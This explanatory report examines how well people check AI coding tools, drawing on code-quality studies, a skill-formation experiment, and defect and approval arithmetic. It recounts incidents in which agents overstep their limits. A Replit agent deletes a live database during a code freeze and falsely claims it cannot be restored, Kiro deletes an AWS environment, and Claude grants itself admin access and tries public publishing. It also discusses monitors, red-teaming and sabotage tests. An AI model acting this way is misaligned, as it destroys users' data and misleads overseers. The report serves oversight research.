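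The number of faults in a finished program depends on how many the author or assistant introduced and how many later checks missed. Suppose an assistant introduces 20 faults in 100 changes and the checks miss a quarter of them, while a person introduces ten in the same number of changes and the checks miss half. Both programs end up with five faults, so a scan of the finished code would not show that the assistant made twice as many mistakes.

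In *Security Vulnerabilities in AI-Generated Code*, Schreiber and Tippe (2025) examined 7,703 GitHub files whose developers had credited an AI tool, and found no identifiable vulnerability in 87.9% of them. However, *What is the Difference Between Me and You?* (2026) points out that the study didn't compare the files with human code that does the same job, so the result doesn't show whether AI-written code is more or less secure than human code.

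Some comparisons suggest that the models themselves write less secure code than people do. *Human-Written vs. AI-Generated Code* (2025) found high-severity vulnerabilities more often in code from AI assistants, although the human-written code was more complex and had more design problems.

In real projects, the difference seems to be much smaller. In *A Large-Scale Comprehensive Measurement of AI-Generated Code in Real-World Repositories*, Mao, Zhao and colleagues (2026) found AI-generated code by searching GitHub for comments such as "generated by ChatGPT". They matched 36,855 pieces of code and 7,471 whole files with human code of similar length, in the same language and project, from before the project's first visible use of AI. CodeQL, a static analysis program, raised 10.04 alerts per 1,000 lines of AI-generated code and 13.56 per 1,000 lines of human code. The rates of high-risk alerts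 were almost identical, at 0.514 and 0.52.

Much of the overall difference comes from harmless code that never runs or has no effect. Such code accounted for 44.6% of the alerts in AI-generated code and 51.0% in human code. Without those alerts, AI-generated code has roughly 5.6 alerts per 1,000 lines and human code has 6.6, so the gap shrinks from 26% to about 16%. Results also varied by programming language, with AI-generated code having more high-risk alerts than human code in C, C#, JavaScript and Ruby, but fewer in C++, Java and Python.

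Mao and colleagues suggest that developers select and revise AI suggestions before adding them to a project, which would explain why their results look better than those of studies that test raw model output. This is plausible, but they didn't observe anyone checking the code. Developers who credit ChatGPT in a comment may also be more careful than those who don't. Most of the code came from general chat assistants, so the study provides little evidence about agents that edit many files at once.

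Over 30 and 90 days, developers in this study returned to the AI-generated code more often than to the human code and were slightly more likely to make a change labelled as a fix. A small share of the changes accounted for most of this extra work. As with reverts, the number of fixes depends on how many faults people notice.

### What happens after agents' changes are merged

Studies of agents have also found few large differences. *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* compared 2,275 merged pull requests from agents with 2,275 from people, all in Python projects. The agents' changes introduced bugs about as often as the human ones or less often, and most of the differences weren't statistically significant. But the comparison includes only merged changes, so developers had already rejected the agents' worst work. Developers also used agents mainly for repetitive, clearly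 defined tasks, where mistakes are probably rarer.

*Detecting AI Coding Agents in Open Source* (2026) found that developers reverted 1.1% of Claude Code's commits, a rate 32% lower than for human commits. The rate for OpenHands, another coding agent, was 34% higher than for human commits. So a single fault rate for all agents makes little sense, though people may also give the two agents different work.

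The same study looked at files in which a person later fixed a bug, and checked who had made the last change before the fix. If AI's changes caused bugs as often as other changes, AI's share of those last changes should be about the same as its share of all changes. For Claude Code, it was only a third as large. This may understate how often Claude Code causes bugs, because the count covers only fixes by people, and a developer who has Claude Code write a feature probably also asks it to repair the feature. AI-written code also tends to be newer, so its faults have had less time to appear.

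None of these studies supports the claim that AI-generated code in real projects is generally much worse than human code. They also don't show that checking is as good as before, because better models could have offset weaker checks.

### Faults that nobody caught

The clearest evidence about missed faults comes from *Debt Behind the AI Boom* (2026), in which Liu, Widyasari and colleagues examined 302,579 AI-authored commits in 6,299 GitHub projects. They ran standard code checkers on each changed file before and after the commit, and counted an issue as new if it appeared on a line the commit had changed. They then checked whether each new issue was still in the project's latest version.

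About 9.1% of the commits introduced at least one issue, for a total of 484,366 issues. Of these, 89.3% were "code smells", which make code harder to maintain but don't necessarily break it. Only 1.7% of the commits (5,142) introduced a possible security weakness, and 0.5% (1,650) introduced an error that could make the program fail. The researchers inspected a sample of the reported issues by hand and found that about 86% were real.

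Some faults remained for weeks. In Firecrawl, a popular program for collecting text from websites, the agent Devin added a line that used an undefined variable, so the program would fail whenever it reached that line. The maintainer removed the error 42 days later. In a Microsoft project, Copilot built a database query by inserting a name supplied by the user, which could let an attacker add commands. That weakness also lasted several weeks. However, a maintainer of the web-archiving program ArchiveBox corrected careless error handling within hours.

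The researchers found these faults with ordinary checkers that any project can run, and undefined variables are among the easiest errors for them to detect. In these cases, the model wrote faulty code, and the project either lacked such a check or ignored its result. A reviewer who missed the error may not have been careless, because a line with an undefined variable can look correct unless the reader searches for the definition.

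Overall, 22.7% of the issues were still in the latest version. The share was about the same for issues more than nine months old (22.8%) as for those under three months old (21.3%). This suggests that developers mostly remove issues early, if they remove them at all, and that the rest may stay for a long time. But some of the issues that disappeared may have done so only because someone deleted or rewrote the file for another reason, and maintainers may have seen some of the remaining issues and decided they were harmless.

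The AI-authored commits introduced about 1.5 times as many security issues as they fixed, but removed slightly more code smells than they added. Liu and colleagues conclude that AI handles simple, repetitive problems better than those that require an understanding of the program. That may be true, but the study had no comparison group of human commits, which might show the same pattern. Any new code can add weaknesses, and existing ones often remain until someone looks for them.

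Other research gives little reason to assume that reviewers stop insecure changes. *The Quiet Contributions* (2026) studied agents' pull requests that developers had accepted or rejected without discussion. Adding or removing vulnerabilities made no difference to a change's chance of acceptance. However, 98.53% of the changes left the number of vulnerabilities the same, so security could have influenced few of the decisions. *Beyond Bug Fixes* (2026) found that agents whose bug fixes were merged faster or more often didn't consistently produce better code. The fixes contained fewer bugs than code smells, but the bugs were often severe.

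### Why learning less makes checking harder

Developers who let AI write code may also learn less about how the code works, which could make them worse at checking it. In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) tested whether such developers learn less. They recruited 52 programmers who had never used Trio, a Python library that lets a program carry out several operations at the same time. Nearly all had at least four years' experience.

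The participants had up to 35 minutes to work on two tasks with Trio. Half of them, chosen at random, could ask a chat assistant based on OpenAI's GPT-4o, which could write complete, correct solutions. The rest had only the instructions and web search. Everyone then took a 14-question quiz without AI.

The group with AI averaged about 50% on the quiz and the other group about 65%, a statistically significant difference (p = 0.010). Anthropic, which supported the research, gives the second figure as 67% in the text of its summary and about 65% in the chart. The lower figure better fits the gap reported in the paper, which is 4.15 marks out of 27, or 15 percentage points. The AI group finished in about 23 minutes and the other group in about 25, a difference that may be due to chance. On average, the participants with AI learned less and did not clearly save time.

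The gap was largest on questions about finding errors and smallest on questions about what a piece of code does. Shen and Tamkin attribute this to people learning from their own mistakes. The median participant without AI ran into three errors during the tasks, compared with one for those with AI. Many of these errors came from ideas specific to Trio. For example, if a programmer leaves out the word "await" before certain operations, the program prepares them but never carries them out. Someone who has spent five minutes tracking down that mistake will probably look for it in future.

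A reviewer who hasn't learned this can read the same code, understand its general purpose and see nothing wrong, because the fault is a missing word. The assistant may also miss the fault in its own code, and a test will reveal it only if the test depends on the skipped operation. Like Bainbridge's plant operators, the programmers who used AI missed practice they would need later.

Quiz scores seem to have depended heavily on how participants used AI. Those who had it write the code, or who kept asking it to find their errors, averaged between 24% and 39%. Those who asked about concepts or asked for explanations averaged between 65% and 86%. But these averages come from groups of two to seven people, with only two behind the 86% figure, and participants chose their own way of working. Those who were more interested in Trio may have both asked better questions and learned more.

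Goedecke, in *How does AI impact skill formation?*, objects to people treating the paper as proof that AI makes programmers slower and dumber. The paper doesn't prove that, because participants who used AI learned less about a new tool in one session but didn't lose a skill they already had. They also had no job that depended on knowing Trio. Nobody in the experiment had to review AI-generated code later, so the effect on checking is an inference, though a reasonable one given the results on finding errors. Shen and Tamkin expect agents to reduce learning further because agents require even less participation.

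### The Replit database

In July 2025, Jason Lemkin, founder of the software business community SaaStr, was building an application on Replit, a website where an AI agent writes and runs programs. Nolan (2025) reported in *An AI-powered coding tool wiped out a software company's database* that the agent deleted his live database even though he had declared a code freeze, a temporary ban on changes.

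Lemkin hadn't approved the deletion. According to SFist (2025), he shared screenshots in which the agent wrote that it had disregarded a directive to "always show all proposed changes before implementing". The agent also gave panic as the reason for the deletion, and many headlines repeated this. A language model can produce a plausible explanation for almost anything when a user asks for one, so the agent's explanation is poor evidence of the cause.

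The evidence for the deletion itself is better, because Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, confirmed it. California Insider's *AI Coding Platform Deletes Entire Company Database, Then Denies It* quotes him as saying that an agent "in development" had deleted data from the production database, and that this "should never be possible". Developers normally test changes on a separate copy, so that mistakes don't affect the data in real use. Here the agent could reach the real data, and the freeze was an instruction it could fail to follow.

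The agent also produced a false statement that nobody could restore the data. The Stack reports that Lemkin seemed to believe this, although Replit's documentation described a rollback that also reverses database changes. According to the software engineer Jack Vanlightly, Lemkin tried the rollback anyway and got his data back. Masad said that Replit had backups too, and promised a refund. If Lemkin had not checked the agent's statement, he might have given up data that he could recover.

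Some records of the case still describe the data loss as permanent, although the user recovered the data. One is the OECD's *Replit AI Coding Tool Deletes Live Production Database and Fakes Data* (2025), an entry in a public monitor of AI incidents whose text is partly AI-generated. A count of the damage based on such entries would include the recovered data as a loss.

### The AWS disruption and Kiro

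The second case was at Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud computing business. The Financial Times reported that in mid-December 2025 engineers let Kiro, the company's coding agent, change a system that customers use. The agent chose to "delete and recreate the environment", and the interruption lasted 13 hours, according to The Standard's account of the article. The Financial Times relied on four unnamed people who knew about the matter, according to TechRadar's *Recent AWS issues blamed on AI tools*. AWS never published its internal report.

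Amazon publicly rejected the newspaper's interpretation. It attributed the interruption to "user error", specifically a misconfigured role (a set of access rights), and said the same could happen with any developer tool or manual action. The interruption affected only Cost Explorer, which customers use to see what they spend on AWS, in one of 39 regions. Amazon said it had received no customer inquiries about it.

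Both sides of the argument describe an agent with more access than it should have had. The Financial Times's *Tech giant blames ‘user error, not AI error’ for incident in December* quotes Amazon as saying that Kiro asks for authorisation by default, but that the engineer had "broader permissions than expected". The Decoder's *AWS AI coding tool decided to "delete and recreate" a customer-facing system* reports that the tools had the same access as a human operator, and that AWS made review by a colleague mandatory only after the incident.

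Broad permissions explain why the agent was able to delete the environment, but it is unclear whether anyone approved the deletion itself. According to The Stack, a senior employee told the newspaper that the engineers had let the agent resolve a problem "without intervention". That could mean nobody saw an approval prompt, or that someone approved the task as a whole without looking at each step. The service returned, and neither side's account mentions lost data.

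Gizmodo agrees with Amazon that a person could have made the same error, but notes that an agent made this one. Calling the accident "user error" accounts for the wrong access rights that made it possible, but leaves out the agent's choice to delete the environment, which caused it.

Unnamed employees also told the Financial Times about an earlier outage involving Amazon Q Developer, another of the company's AI tools. Amazon, which has an interest in protecting its product, called the claim that a second event had affected AWS "entirely false". Outsiders can't tell who is right, so this alleged outage shouldn't count as an established case.

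### Smaller accidents, and how often they happen

Accidents also happen outside companies' live systems. Vanlightly describes how Gemini CLI, Google's command-line agent, deleted files belonging to Anurag Gupta, a user who was only trying it out. Vanlightly came across the story by chance a few days after reading about Replit. Many similar accidents are probably known only to the person who lost the files.

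For this reason, we can't tell from case reports how often agents delete data or disrupt services. Suppose people run 100 million agent sessions in a year and the public hears of ten serious deletions. If every serious deletion becomes public, one session in ten million ends that way. If only one in 100 becomes public, there were actually 1,000, or one in every 100,000 sessions.

Developers often let agents act without asking permission, yet few disasters are well documented, which is some evidence that disasters are rare relative to use. But companies have good reasons to keep accidents private, and a user who restores a backup within minutes may not think the accident worth reporting. Journalists prefer cases with a famous company or an agent that seems to confess, so the best-known accidents are unlikely to be typical.

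The cases also can't show whether an approval prompt would have prevented the damage. Lemkin might have refused a clearly worded request to delete his database, but most of Anthropic's testers approved a dangerous command that appeared among ordinary prompts. The cases don't show whether agents are more dangerous than people with the same access, either. Engineers deleted live databases by mistake long before they had coding agents, and a fair comparison would need the number of such mistakes per task for both agents and people.

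## How do these habits combine into hazards, and which changes help?

Skipping a check does the most damage when the other checks are also weak, and the habits described so far can weaken several checks at once. A developer who skims a change because its tests pass is relying on whoever wrote the tests, and a colleague who then approves the change quickly is relying on the developer.

### How ordinary shortcuts reinforce one another

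Hollnagel, who wrote about work-as-imagined, also developed the functional resonance analysis method (FRAM). An analyst using FRAM lists the activities that make up a job, called functions, describes how each one normally varies, and traces how the result of one affects the others. In a code review, for example, the reviewer receives a pull request, follows the company's review rules, has limited time, and produces a decision.

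Hollnagel uses "resonance" for the way everyday variations in coupled functions can reinforce one another, so that something goes wrong without any single part failing. The term comes from physics, where small, well-timed pushes can build up a large swing. *Introduction to FRAM* adds that failures and successes have the same source. Skimming a routine change usually saves time and does no harm, but occasionally it lets a serious fault through.

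Suppose a developer asks an agent to fix the online shop's delivery rule but doesn't say whether the £50 is calculated before or after discounts. The agent guesses wrong and writes a test based on the same guess. The test passes, so the developer only skims the diff. When the agent asks to apply the new rule to existing orders, the developer approves because the last 40 prompts were harmless. The reviewer reads the agent's clear explanation, sees that the test passed, and approves the pull request. Each step seems ordinary, but together they cause the shop to charge some customers the wrong amount.

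Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk*, applied FRAM to a coding agent at a typical AI company. In their model, the pull request review is the only point where a reviewer has to combine four independent sources of information into a single decision to accept or reject the code. These are the developer's endorsement, the agent's code and explanation, the company's rules, and a risk score from an automated monitor, which may arrive only after the merge. A reviewer who reads the agent's explanation first may just confirm that the code matches it. Carlucci and colleagues don't think time pressure is the only cause, since the explanation can influence a careful reviewer too.

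They also describe how checks could weaken together over months. A company under pressure to work faster may add exceptions to its permissions, remove alarms that have never caught a problem, and leave its review rules unchanged while the number of pull requests grows. Each decision may be reasonable by itself, but if all of them respond to the same pressure, a problem that one check misses is more likely to get past the others.

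These patterns are plausible, but nobody has confirmed them at a real company. FRAM is meant for observing how people actually work, but Carlucci and colleagues had only public documents, which describe how people imagine the work is done. They also used a language model to suggest patterns, and discarded two that didn't hold up.

According to *Proceedings of the 20th International Overture Workshop* (2022), which describes an earlier use of FRAM in software development, human activities often vary more than technological ones. Carlucci and colleagues had to drop that assumption for coding agents, because an agent's output varies about as much as a person's and arrives much faster.

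### How many defects get through

A calculation with invented numbers shows how quickly small lapses add up. Suppose a team's new code contains 100 serious defects. An author who reads everything catches 50, tests catch half of the other 50, and a reviewer catches 40% of the remaining 25, which leaves 15.

Now suppose the author reads only half of the code, and an overloaded reviewer catches 20% instead of 40%. If the defects are spread evenly, the author catches 25 and the tests catch half of the other 75. The reviewer catches 20% of what remains, which leaves 30. In general:

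defects left = defects at the start × (1 − a) × (1 − t) × (1 − r)

Here a, t and r are the shares that the author, the tests and the reviewer catch of the defects that reach them.

| How the team works | Left after the author | Left after the tests | Left after the reviewer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Author reads everything, reviewer has time | 50 | 25 | 15 |
| Author reads half, reviewer is overloaded | 75 | 37.5 | 30 |
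| Author and reviewer each assume the other has checked | 100 | 50 | 50 |

If only the author reads less, 22.5 defects get through instead of 15, and if only the reviewer is overloaded, 20 get through. The author's lapse multiplies the total by 1.5 and the reviewer's by about 1.33, so together they double it to 30. If the team also writes twice as much code with the same rate of defects, 60 get through.

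In the last row, the author doesn't read the code because a colleague will review it, and the colleague approves it assuming the author has read it. Carlucci and colleagues list this "diffusion of responsibility" among the ways oversight can fail. The records would still show passing tests and an approval. The reviewer's mistake also does the most harm in this situation, because a reviewer who catches 40% of the remaining defects would find 20 if the author has read nothing, but only ten if the author has read everything.

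The formula assumes that each check catches the same share of defects whatever the earlier checks missed. That is optimistic if the checks are based on the same misunderstanding. For example, if the author and reviewer are as careful as in the first row, but the agent wrote the tests and those tests catch only 10% of what the author missed, 27 defects remain, nearly as many as in the second row.

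### When the schedule assumes too much speed

If managers overestimate how much time AI saves, they may leave too little time for verification. Suppose a feature takes 40 hours without AI, including 12 hours of verification, and needs the same 12 hours with AI. A manager who believes that AI saves 20% allows 32 hours. If AI saves only 4%, the work takes 38.4 hours. A team that meets the deadline by cutting only verification has to drop 6.4 of the 12 hours.

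Even an accurate estimate of the author's time can cause this problem. METR's first trial didn't count the hours colleagues spent on review, so a saving measured that way doesn't justify a smaller review team. If authors finish sooner and start more changes, the team needs more time for review.

The claim that misjudging how much AI speeds up work leads to less checking is an inference. The most relevant case, studied by He et al., is a company that told its engineers to double their output. The load on each reviewer then doubled, but output changed little when the company announced the target. It rose as individual developers started using AI, so the extra code probably put more pressure on reviewers than the target did. Some developers may also have worked longer instead of checking less, since the share of activity outside normal hours rose from 7% to 11%.

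A manager would probably notice and correct an unrealistic schedule if the team kept checking everything and finished late. But if the team finishes on time by checking less, the schedule looks accurate, and the manager may even shorten the next one.

### When human approval counts as protection

A company may argue that its coding agents are safe because a human approves each action. Its logs can prove that somebody clicked "approve", but the protection depends on two other numbers:

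share of dangerous actions stopped = share that triggers a prompt × share of those that the person rejects

A company could describe its safeguard in the same words whether it stops most dangerous commands or very few. Suppose an agent attempts 20 dangerous commands in a year. If every command triggers an approval prompt and people reject 90%, two run. If saved allow-rules let half of the commands run without a prompt and people reject 13.6% of the rest, as the testers in Anthropic's experiment did, about 19 run.

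The testers' rate may not apply to a particular company, because volunteers in the independent experiments caught far more than the testers did. A company that relies on human approval therefore needs to measure how much its own people catch under normal working conditions. Without that figure, it may give agents wider access or go without backups because it thinks approval prompts will prevent accidents. This is also an inference, but it is a common way for an untested safeguard to make a system less safe.

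Outsiders can rarely check such claims. Carlucci and colleagues found that in their published documents, AI companies describe lists of allowed commands, sandboxes and other restrictions, but don't say who keeps the policies behind them up to date. Somebody may well do so internally. Carlucci and colleagues also cite OpenAI's report that it monitors about 99.9% of its internal coding agents' traffic, with a delay of 30 minutes. Such monitoring can reveal a harmful command and help limit the damage, but it comes too late to stop a deletion that takes a few seconds.

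*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* calls approval of AI-written output without comprehension "meaningless". That is too strong for approving commands, since a person who doesn't understand the program can still refuse a command that would delete its database. It is closer to the truth for code, because a person who doesn't understand a change can only judge whether it looks familiar.

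### What each remedy is for

| Change | Failure it addresses | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Prompts only for consequential actions | People stop reading frequent prompts | Dependence on the system that sorts the actions |
| Review of plans | The agent misunderstands the task | Time before the work starts |
| Restricted access and recoverable backups | A harmful action gets past every check | Setup and maintenance |
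| Stronger tests | Readers overlook a fault | Writing and updating the tests |
| Smaller changes | Reviewers can't take in a large change | More changes to coordinate |
| Required sign-off | Everyone assumes somebody else has checked | Reviewers' time |
| Seeded checks of reviewers | Nobody knows how much the reviewers catch | Preparing and removing planted faults |

### Fewer prompts and better plans

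*When Skills Tell Agents Not to Ask* (2026) cites a recommendation by Shavit and colleagues to require human approval for consequential or irreversible actions. An automated check could handle other actions, which would spare developers most of the prompts they now approve out of habit. The evidence that developers would read the remaining prompts more closely is weak, because Yan's participants did no better with ten prompts than with 18. Developers can also undermine this arrangement with "skills", reusable instructions for agents that can include using an option to skip a confirmation.

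The main objection is that something has to recognise the consequential actions first, and the text of a command may not be enough to identify them. *Shall We Approve?* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a command that clears out old build files and rebuilds a program. In one project, it deletes only files that the computer can regenerate. In another, the same command also deletes the source code and its history, because the project defines "clean" differently.

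The Caper system saves a snapshot of an isolated environment, runs the agent's command there, and records the effects. A language model then compares a short report of those effects with the user's request. If the model rejects the command, Caper restores the snapshot and gives the agent the reason.

The researchers tested Caper on 102 tasks in which a harmless-looking command started a tool that deleted or overwrote a protected file. Harm occurred in 7.8% of the tasks with Caper, compared with 35.3% to 94.1% with six existing systems. Caper wrongly blocked 1.0% of matching tasks in which the tool was harmless. The researchers built these tasks themselves, and each system attempted each task only once, so Caper may perform worse in ordinary use. Running every command under observation also takes extra computing power.

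Caper replaces the human approver, but a person could also use its report of effects. Hossain's participants did better when the prompt explained the consequences. Better information may therefore help people more than fewer prompts would, though it slows each decision.

Reviewing a plan can catch an agent's misunderstanding before it writes any code. Claude Code's users reject plans far more often than commands, but nobody has measured what share of bad plans they catch. Plan review also can't replace a check on consequential actions, because a plan doesn't cover everything the agent will do. Anthropic describes a case in which Claude failed to upload a report to an internal drive and tried to publish it on a public code-sharing site instead. Auto mode blocked the attempt, which a developer who had approved a plan to upload the report would have had no reason to expect.

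### Limiting the damage

Restricting an agent's access works even when nobody is paying attention. An agent that can't reach the live database can't delete it, whatever the developer approves. Anthropic gives another example in which Claude, asked to set up read-only access to billing data, chose a role with full administrative control. Auto mode detected the mismatch, but a fixed limit on the roles an agent may grant would have blocked that choice without relying on a model's judgement.

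Backups help when a harmful action succeeds. The user in the Replit case got his data back because the system could reverse the deletion. A backup is only useful if the agent can't delete it too and somebody has checked that it can be restored. Restoring a backup or snapshot can't make leaked passwords or other data secret again, which is why Caper's sandbox has no outbound network access.

The main objection is upkeep, which Anthropic acknowledges for sandboxes. If the restrictions keep blocking legitimate work, developers may add exceptions or switch to bypass mode, which could leave them less protected than a looser sandbox would. Carlucci and colleagues recommend that auditors check how many exceptions exist and how old they are, since a temporary one can easily become permanent.

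No experiment has compared restricting agents' access with the other remedies in real work. But this remedy doesn't rely on people reading prompts carefully, and in both the Replit and AWS accidents the agents had more access than they needed. Restricting access is therefore the most sensible first step against destructive commands. It does little about faulty code that a team reviews, merges and releases in the normal way.

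### Better checks on the code

Stronger tests can make up for some of the reading that people skip. In the second row of the defect calculation, raising the share of defects that the tests catch from 50% to 75% would cut the number remaining from 30 to 15, matching the careful team. The evidence for basic automated checks is fairly good, since Liu and colleagues used ordinary code checkers to find faults that projects had left in place for weeks.

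Adding tests helps less if the agent writes them from its own understanding of the task. Carlucci and colleagues describe a cycle in which an agent's code and tests become part of the project, which then guides the agent's next task. A mistaken assumption can then become the standard for judging later work. To avoid this, a person who knows what the shop promised its customers could write down the expected charges for a few orders before the agent starts. That takes time and only covers the cases the person thinks of.

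Smaller pull requests are meant to help reviewers who face more code than they can take in at once. At the company that He and colleagues studied, the share of pull requests with ten lines or fewer fell by nine percentage points, and the share with human comments also fell. Many other things changed at the same time, so this doesn't show that smaller pull requests would have helped reviewers catch more faults.

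Splitting a change also doesn't reduce the total amount of code. Ten pull requests of 61 lines contain as much code as about 17 of 35 lines, and each additional pull request needs a description and may have to wait for a reviewer. A fault in how two parts work together may be harder to see if the parts are submitted separately. If the company rewards people for the number of pull requests, small changes become an easy way to look productive.

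Required sign-off makes someone responsible for checking each change. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* cites 1996 experiments by Mosier and colleagues in which people who felt accountable for their decisions checked more and relied less on automation. AWS made review by a colleague mandatory after the Kiro accident. An objection on the blog Last Week in AWS is that these reviews require the people Amazon has been laying off by the thousands.

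Amazon disputes a later report about its shopping site. According to Rogelberg (2026), in *Proceed with caution*, the Financial Times reported that senior engineers would have to sign off on AI-assisted changes by junior and mid-level colleagues. Amazon says it introduced no such requirement. It also says that only one of the outages involved an AI tool, and that an engineer had followed inaccurate advice the tool took from an outdated internal wiki. If that is right, a sign-off rule for AI-written code would not have covered the mistake.

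Sign-off can also become a formality. In He and colleagues' study, the typical reviewer's approvals without a comment roughly doubled after developers adopted AI. A stricter check would be the "comprehension audit", in which independent auditors choose a piece of work and ask the people responsible to explain it without help from AI. If they can't, work on it stops until they can. Auditing only a sample would save time, but nobody has yet reported whether such audits reduce faults.

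### Testing the reviewers

A company that makes these changes still won't know how much its reviewers catch. To find out, it could plant known faults in code awaiting review, or dangerous commands among ordinary prompts, and count how many are rejected. If reviewers catch 20 of 50 planted faults, the estimated catch rate is 40%, with a margin of error of about 14 percentage points. That is precise enough to distinguish the careful reviewer in the defect calculation from the overloaded one.

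The clearest benefit so far comes from testing Anthropic's automated reviewer, auto mode. Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, inserted artificial attacks into records of real coding work and told Anthropic which ones auto mode had missed. Anthropic improved auto mode, and Apollo tested it again on attacks that Anthropic had never seen. The improved version caught about half of the attacks that the earlier version had missed, but missed about 2% of those that the earlier version had caught. Across both sets of attacks, the miss rate fell from 12% to 7%.

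Anthropic's experiment with paid testers shows that planted commands can safely measure people's attention, but it doesn't show that regular testing would make people more careful. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* describes a related proposal by Chan and colleagues, "oversight red-teaming", in which a company tests whether its checks would catch an AI instructed to sabotage the company's research. The proposal is mainly about automated checks and includes no results.

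Developers may reasonably object to colleagues planting faults in their work. They could lose time on invented problems, and managers could punish individuals for low scores caused by a shortage of time. A company can reduce these problems by telling people that tests will happen, reporting results only for whole teams, and automatically blocking planted faults from being merged. But people who expect tests may read more carefully than usual, and planted faults may be easier to spot than real ones, so the measured detection rate could be too high.

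The results can also go out of date quickly. Carlucci and colleagues point out that a new model can change an agent's behaviour overnight, while the checks still suit the old one. If the new model makes fewer obvious mistakes and more subtle ones, reviewers who caught 40% of the old faults may catch a much smaller share of the new ones. A company would therefore need to repeat the test after each major upgrade.
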